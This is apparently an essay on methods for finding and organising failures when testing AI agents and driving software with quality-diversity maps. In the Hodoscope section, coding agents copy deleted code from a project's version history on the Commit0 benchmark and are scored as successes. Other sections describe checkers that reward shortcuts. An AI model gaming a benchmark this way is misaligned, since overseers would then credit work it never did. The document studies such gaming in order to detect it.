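Testers tend to return to areas where they have already found failures. In *Beyond Testers' Biases*, Yang, Rustogi and colleagues (2023) asked 20 graduate students to test how well ChatGPT could judge a text's stance on feminism and on climate change. Each student tested one subject with a list of related topics generated by a language model, and the other without a list. With the list, students named 57.6% more topics worth testing, and those topics fell into 47.7% more groups. Without the list, they increasingly refined topics they already had. Students could pick topics straight from the list, so part of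 the gain is convenience.

The students found about 11 failing tests per session with or without the list, so the number of failures did not show that they tested a narrower range without it. The list also introduced its own bias, because students who used it rarely explored science and technology, while the others did. *Rolling in the deep of cognitive and AI biases* (2024) cites further studies in which software testers designed tests to confirm that a program works instead of tests that might prove it wrong.

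These studies are about choosing tests, so they apply to choosing axes only by analogy. But a tester who is sure a car can handle gentle roads will probably choose axes that describe bends.

### Five ways to lose a failure

The table lists the points at which a failure can drop out of sight, with invented examples from driving.

| Why the archive has no trace of the failure | Example | Where a trace remains |
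|---|---|---|
| The scenario generator cannot produce the conditions | The simulator has no fog | Only in real use |
| No axis separates it from a more severe failure | F7 shares a cell with F1 on Map 2 | In the log, as a failure |
| It lies outside an axis's range or category list | The speed axis ends at 30 m/s and the car leaves the road at 35 | In the log, as a failure |
| The tester dropped the axis because nobody could measure the feature | How worn the lane markings look | In the log, as a failure |
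| The failure test does not call it a failure | The car stays on the road but forces a cyclist off it | In the log, as a pass |

No choice of axes can reveal a failure if the generator can't produce the conditions that cause it. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) traces such errors to a mismatch between the simulator's description of the world and the real world. If the simulator leaves out something that matters, several real situations correspond to one simulated one, and the agent can't tell them apart. Suppose a simulator has cars but no ambulances. A driving program that holds its lane when a vehicle comes up fast behind it could pass every simulated test and then block a real ambulance.

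When a test's value falls beyond the end of an axis, some programs put the test in the last cell, where a more severe ordinary failure can displace it, and others discard the test. On an axis of categories, a labeling model that must choose from the list will put an unfamiliar failure in whichever category seems closest.

*AgentRx* (2026) describes a way to check a category list. Three annotators read failed runs of language-model agents from three domains and derived categories from them. They merged and refined the categories until new runs revealed no new kinds of failure. Then they froze the definitions and applied them to runs from a domain they had not used to write them. A tester can repeat this check and count the runs that fit no category.

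Dropping an axis, as Zohdinasab and colleagues did with the smoothness of digits, has the same effect as never having thought of it.

### When the failure test is wrong

When the failure test misses a failure, the map shows the run as a pass, so the mistake is hard to see. A test that checks only the final state will pass an agent that reaches the right result by a dangerous route, as *AgentAtlas* (2026) points out. For example, an office agent might send the correct invoice after reading a colleague's private mail.

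Tests that a program writes are especially prone to such errors. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used language models to turn benchmark tasks into new tests, each with its own checker. It rejected 349 of 1,451 attempts because the checker failed a correct solution or passed an agent that did nothing. A reviewing model then rejected 638 of the attempts that had passed this filter. In 323 of the 1,451 attempts, the checker did not examine the outcome that the task asked for, and in 565 it rewarded a shortcut. Checkers that people write and use for years may be better, but the usual sanity check is the same filter that those 638 attempts passed.

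A language model that reads the whole run is not a reliable substitute for a good checker. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) cites a study that tested how well five judging models, prompted in five ways, could spot runs that only looked successful. No combination scored above 0.65 on AUROC, which is the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing scores 0.5. Omissions are the hardest to catch, because a run with a skipped step looks like ordinary text and tool use.

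A failure test can also exclude too much. Zhao and colleagues left out scenes that the robot always failed, partly because some might be impossible. Betten and colleagues kept a test only if at least one of a set of trained agents passed it. In Space Invaders, only about 38% of the failures that one search found met this condition. As Betten and colleagues suspect, many of the others were probably impossible. But they trained all the agents with the same algorithm, and if the agents share a weakness, this filter removes the tests that reveal it.

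Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning*, use a search instead of other agents to decide whether a failure is the agent's fault. Their program starts from a state in which the agent got into danger and looks for a way of acting that stays safe whatever chance events follow. If it finds one, the agent was at fault. For example, a car that accelerates toward a wall is at fault, but one that an object hits unexpectedly may not be. The search must be able to restart the simulation from any state, and Jain and colleagues ran it on planning and control benchmarks, which are much simpler than a full driving simulator with cameras.

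### The low sun in the driving example

In the invented driving example, neither map showed cause D, the strip of repaired asphalt that the camera software mistakes for a lane line. Suppose the simulator also recorded the sun's height, and only F7 happened under a low sun, which makes the strip shine like paint. Adding sun height to Map 2 as a third axis, split into low and high, gives eight cells.

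| Cell | Failures that land in it | Elite | Cause of the elite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, steady steering, high sun | F1, F2 | F1 | A |
| Fast, steady steering, low sun | F7 | F7 | D |
| Slow, steady steering, high sun | F5 | F5 | C |
| Slow, unsteady steering, high sun | F3, F4, F6 | F4 | B |
| The other four cells | none | none | none |

The map now keeps all four causes, although its coverage has fallen from three of four cells to four of eight. A tester who looked only at coverage would conclude that adding the sun as an axis made the map worse.

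Only a tester who suspects the sun would add this axis. Rain, traffic, road surface and time since the last camera cleaning are equally plausible, and the tester can't add everything. Ten extra axes with two intervals each would turn Map 2's four cells into 4,096, nearly one for every test in a budget of 5,000. The map would then keep almost every failing run, and the tester would be back to reading a list of failures. A generated list of topics like the one Yang and colleagues used could suggest the sun, but the tester would still have to choose it over the other candidates.

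### A nearly full map can miss the worst failure

*Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (Shihab and Afrin, 2026) gives two reasons why a map with high coverage may still hide many failures. A process reward model is a program that scores each step of written reasoning, such as a solution to a math problem. The tests edit a correct solution so that its answer is wrong, and look for edits that raise the score anyway. The map sorts these edits into five kinds, such as padding the solution with plausible checks, and five sizes.

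Shihab and Afrin point out that two edits in the same cell can differ greatly in meaning, and that a new kind of edit falls outside the 25 cells. Even if all 25 were filled, a sixth kind of edit could therefore work better than any edit in them.

The other reason comes from a simulated map of 576 cells on which they knew the severity of every cell. The map had a few dangerous regions and many harmless ones, and the worst cell had a severity of 1. They ran MAP-Elites on it and treated every cell the search reached as repaired.

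| Cells covered | Severity of the worst uncovered cell |
|---|---|
| 29% | 1.00 |
| 55% | 0.95 |
| 82% | 0.95 |
| 96% | 0.62 |
| 99.8% | 0.15 |

Raising coverage from 55% to 82% did not reduce the severity of the worst uncovered cell. At 96% coverage, about 23 cells were left, and one of them was still more than half as severe as the worst cell on the original map. Shihab and Afrin prove that the share of cells covered cannot guarantee anything about the worst cell, because that cell may always be among those left over. A real search is at a disadvantage compared with this simulation, because it can reach a cell without finding the worst test in it.

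### Save every run and file it again under other axes

The easiest way to check an archive depends on having saved every run, which testers must decide to do before the search. The log should include passing runs, because any failures that a faulty test misses will be recorded as passes. If a run has 1,000 steps with eight numbers each, 5,000 runs take up about 160 megabytes. Storing a 64-by-64-pixel color picture at every step of those runs would take about 61 gigabytes before compression. When the simulator is repeatable, the scenario and the seed are enough to recreate a run.

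Testers who keep a log can file failures after the search. Betten and colleagues, for example, sorted at least 20,000 failures into an archive after MDPFuzz, a tool without a map, had found them.

A tester can do the same with the seven crashes. A search on Map 1 keeps F1, F2, F4 and F6, which hides causes C and D. Re-sorting the log by the axes of Map 2 puts F5 in its own cell, which recovers cause C without any new simulation. F7 stays hidden because it still shares a cell with F1.

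Some of the road maps by Zohdinasab and colleagues showed a clear region of likely failures and another showed none, but each pair of axes had guided its own search, so the maps showed different roads. In a later study of explanations, they held the tests fixed. They grouped 250 misread images of the digit 5 in two ways. One grouping used the cells of maps with hand-made axes, such as boldness and discontinuity. The other put together images with similar heatmaps, which mark the pixels with the most influence on the network's answer. They did the same with 250 misjudged film reviews.

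To compare the groupings, they computed each group's impurity, this time with the other method's groups as the labels instead of passes and failures:

impurity = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + …)

Here pᵢ is the share of the group's members that the other method puts in its group i. The similarity of two groupings is 1 minus the average impurity. Similarity averaged about 0.65, the value for a group of 100 when the other method puts 23 of its members elsewhere. The lowest value, 0.39, came from comparing the map of boldness and discontinuity with one set of heatmap groups.

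The 0.65 figure probably understates the true disagreement, because the measure isn't symmetric and the researchers reported the higher of its two values for each comparison. Very small groups also look pure under any method.

Filing tests again under new axes can recover only those the search produced. A search picks parents from its own map, so it may have made few tests in regions that would look interesting on the new axes.

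### Compare the runs inside one cell

A tester can find F7 on Map 2 without suspecting the sun. Its cell, for fast driving with steady steering, contains three failures, and the log holds their other measurements. All three cars left the road at 14 meters per second, but the tightest bends on their roads had radii of 12, 13 and 40 meters. The failure on the road with the 40-meter bend is worth replaying, because that car ran off a gentle road at the same speed as the cars that missed hairpins. The replay would show the car following the strip of asphalt.

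A tester can start with the cells that received the most failures. In each, it makes sense to replay the elite and the few runs whose recordings differ most from it, with the measurements rescaled so that no single one dominates the comparison.

Huang and colleagues sorted 961 failures of language-model agents into eight fixed categories. The largest, "incomplete", held 264. When they grouped the failures by cause instead, those 264 fell into 163 groups. A map with one cell for incomplete work would keep only one of the 264, even though some agents planned the action they needed and never took it, while others kept researching until the run ended and never wrote the file.

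The number 163 depends on how strictly the program separates groups. It links pairs of failures with similar causes, then splits any group whose members are not clearly more similar to each other than to failures outside the group. Splitting raised the number of groups from 23 to 505. Without it, one group held 650 of the 961 failures. The finer grouping fits the evidence better, since a judging model agreed with 91.8% of the program's assignments of held-out failures under it, compared with 78.0% under the coarser one. Two people also accepted 90% of the program's descriptions of 30 failures and rejected 83.3% of similar but wrong descriptions.

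Even so, many of the 505 groups may be too narrow. Huang and colleagues tested the proposed causes by writing new tasks that kept the suspected trigger but changed the subject, the data or the file format. They did this for 119 explanations and got at least three usable tasks for 94 of them. Of these, 20 explanations had the same error in at least two-thirds of the new tasks, 26 had it in some but fewer than two-thirds, and 48 had it in none. So about half of the 94 explanations named the wrong cause or described something peculiar to one task.

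The tester can use the same experiment to decide whether two runs in a cell belong together. For F7, the tester would put the repaired strip and the low sun on several other roads. If the car follows the strip on most of them, the failure has its own cause.

When the simulator can restart from any state, the tester can also look for the decision that caused each crash. Jain and colleagues' program works backward through the run until it reaches a state from which the agent could still have avoided the crash, and it marks the agent's decision there as the fault. In F1 the fault would be not braking in time for the bend, and in F7 it would be steering toward the strip.

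### Spend part of the budget without the axes

The checks on the log can't reveal a failure that the search never produced. To find such failures, the tester also has to run scenarios drawn at random from the conditions the agent will meet in use, without using the axes to select them. If 500 of 5,000 tests are chosen this way, a failure that occurs in 1% of ordinary scenarios has a 99% chance of appearing at least once, while one that occurs in 0.1% has a 39% chance.

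Somebody then has to notice it, and a failure test that passes bad runs won't help. Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, built a tool that compares the actions of different agents without any list of misbehaviors. A language model summarizes each action, leaving out details that are specific to the task. The program turns the summaries into points on a plane, with similar actions close together, and computes at each point p

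Δ(p) = density of one agent's actions at p − average density of the other agents' actions at p

A person then reads examples from the places where Δ is high.

They applied the tool to Commit0, a benchmark in which agents must rewrite code deleted from a software project. One cluster was much denser for the model MiniMax-M2.5 than for other models. In it, the agent looked through the project's version history, found the deleted code and copied it. The benchmark had counted these runs as successes. After its maintainers removed the history, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models lost about 12.5 points each.

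Zhong and colleagues also showed a model judge a similar action from another benchmark, which the judge called routine. The judge recognized the problem only after they gave it a report describing the exploit. A category list would have missed the action too, since nobody had yet written down this category.

They also measured how many actions a person would have to read before reaching a confirmed case of misbehavior. Hodoscope prioritizes actions from places where Δ is high and actions unlike those already read. The table gives averages for the three datasets.

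| Order in which the person reads the actions | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | iQuest on SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hodoscope's order | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Hodoscope's order without the comparison between groups | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| Random order | 6 | 91 | 29 |
| Most spread-out actions first, ignoring density | 11 | 149 | 40 |

Reading the most spread-out actions first did worse on average than reading at random, so variety alone was a poor guide to what mattered. Leaving out only the comparison between groups raised the average from 4 actions to 62 on ImpossibleBench, but hardly changed it on the other two datasets. Results for both orders varied widely between repetitions on ImpossibleBench.

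The comparison needs a group that does not share the problem. If every agent had copied from the version history equally often, the difference in density would have been zero. A tester with only one agent can compare it with its previous version, or compare its runs on two sets of tasks, as Zhong and colleagues did for ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks that nobody can solve honestly. What counts as different also depends on which details the summarizing model leaves out.

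### Repair one failure and see which cells empty

A tester can use a repair to check whether the failures in a cell share a cause. Suppose an engineer makes the car brake earlier and reruns the seven scenarios. F1 and F2 now pass, but F7 still fails, so the cell for fast driving with steady steering still holds a failure. A tester who reruns only the elites would see F1 pass and mark the cell as repaired.

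Testers can also learn from which cells lose their failures together. In the robot-arm study, one change to the algorithm fixed both the failure with two bottles in a line and a failure far away on the map.

The repair has to be narrow, because retraining the whole agent changes many things at once, and the tester can't tell which change emptied a cell. When a narrow repair isn't possible, the tester can replace one part of the agent during the rerun. For example, giving the steering software the lane's true position would remove F7 but not F1, which would show that the cause of F7 is in the camera software.

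The rerun should include scenarios that passed before. Eniser, Lin and colleagues, in *Using Action-Policy Testing in RL to Reduce the Number of Bugs*, trained agents on six simple tasks and kept restarting them from states in which tests had found poor performance. They repeated the tests throughout training because an agent that handles a state well can start to fail there as training continues. The number of failures fell clearly in two tasks and slightly in two, and the results for the last two were mixed. In one of those, a simplified traffic intersection, some agents trained this way had more failures than agents trained normally.

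Scenarios that still fail after the repair belong in a new search. The old elites no longer occupy their cells, so milder failures that they had displaced can now appear on the map.

### Compare the archive with incidents from real use

Only real use can reveal what the scenario generator leaves out. For each incident, the tester should compute the values on the map's axes and look up the cell. The result points to the way in which the archive lost the failure:

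- If the cell holds a failure with the same cause, the archive had found it.
- If the cell holds a failure with a different cause, the axes merge the two.
- If the cell is empty, the search never got there, or the failure test passed the runs that did.
- If the incident has no cell, the range or the category list is too narrow.

The tester should also try to recreate the incident in the simulator. If the agent behaves well there, the simulation is missing something that mattered. One incident may not be enough to tell, because the same simulated state can stand for several real situations, and the agent may fail in only some of them. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* therefore combines many observations of each state before labeling it a blind spot.

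Incident reports have gaps of their own. People report crashes, but they seldom report a task that an agent quietly left half done.

Records of ordinary use can also help a tester to decide when to stop looking. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, give a method that bounds the chance that the next session will contain a kind of failure nobody has seen. The tester takes sessions at random from expected use and notes for each one whether it contained a new kind of failure (x = 1) or not (x = 0). For a candidate value u of the chance, the tester multiplies

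W(u) = (1 + λ(u − x₁)) × (1 + λ(u − x₂)) × …

where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how strongly each session counts. As long as the true chance is at least u, this product tends not to grow, and it has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. When it does reach 20, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that the chance is below u.

With u = 0.05 and λ = 1, each session without a new kind of failure multiplies W by 1.05, so 62 of them in a row are enough. A single new kind multiplies W by 0.05, which cancels the progress from about 62 such sessions. The full method averages over many values of λ and many starting points so that the many new failures at the beginning don't permanently distort the count.

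Li and colleagues tried the method on samples from about 5,000 real coding-agent sessions, whose failures they had sorted into 538 kinds. The chance that the next session would show a new kind of failure started at about 15%, when every failure was new, and fell slowly. They needed about 3,000 sessions on average to show that it was below 10%. Rare kinds of failure keep turning up for a long time, even in ordinary use.

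The bound depends on what the tester counts as new. If a failure is new only when it fills an empty cell, the bound leaves out any failures that the axes hide. Li and colleagues suggest counting a failure as new if no existing fix would have prevented it. That definition needs no axes, but somebody has to judge each case. The bound also ignores how severe a failure is, so a rare catastrophe counts the same as a rare nuisance.

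### When chosen axes are enough

Testers still have a strong argument for choosing their own axes. People can read a map whose axes are two quantities they understand, and the map is useful if it helps answer a question they have. The person who sets up the robot arm wants to know how far apart to put the bottles. They can learn this from a map with that distance on one axis, even if each cell merges five causes of failure, because one failure is enough to mark a distance as unsafe.

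Map 1, for example, keeps failures from only two of the four causes, but it correctly shows that crashes can happen on all four kinds of road.

The reply holds when the question is about the axes themselves and the tests also vary the other conditions that matter. If the simulated sun is always high, a map of road shapes may show gentle roads as safe when they are safe only around noon. The reader can't see this on the map, so the tester should list beside the map which conditions the generator varied and which it held fixed.

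It stops holding when an engineer uses the same map as a repair list, because the causes the map hides would go unrepaired. The engineer needs the logged failures grouped by cause. Such a list can still be easy to read. Huang and colleagues gave each group a sentence stating the shared error, such as stopping after a calculation without saving the file.
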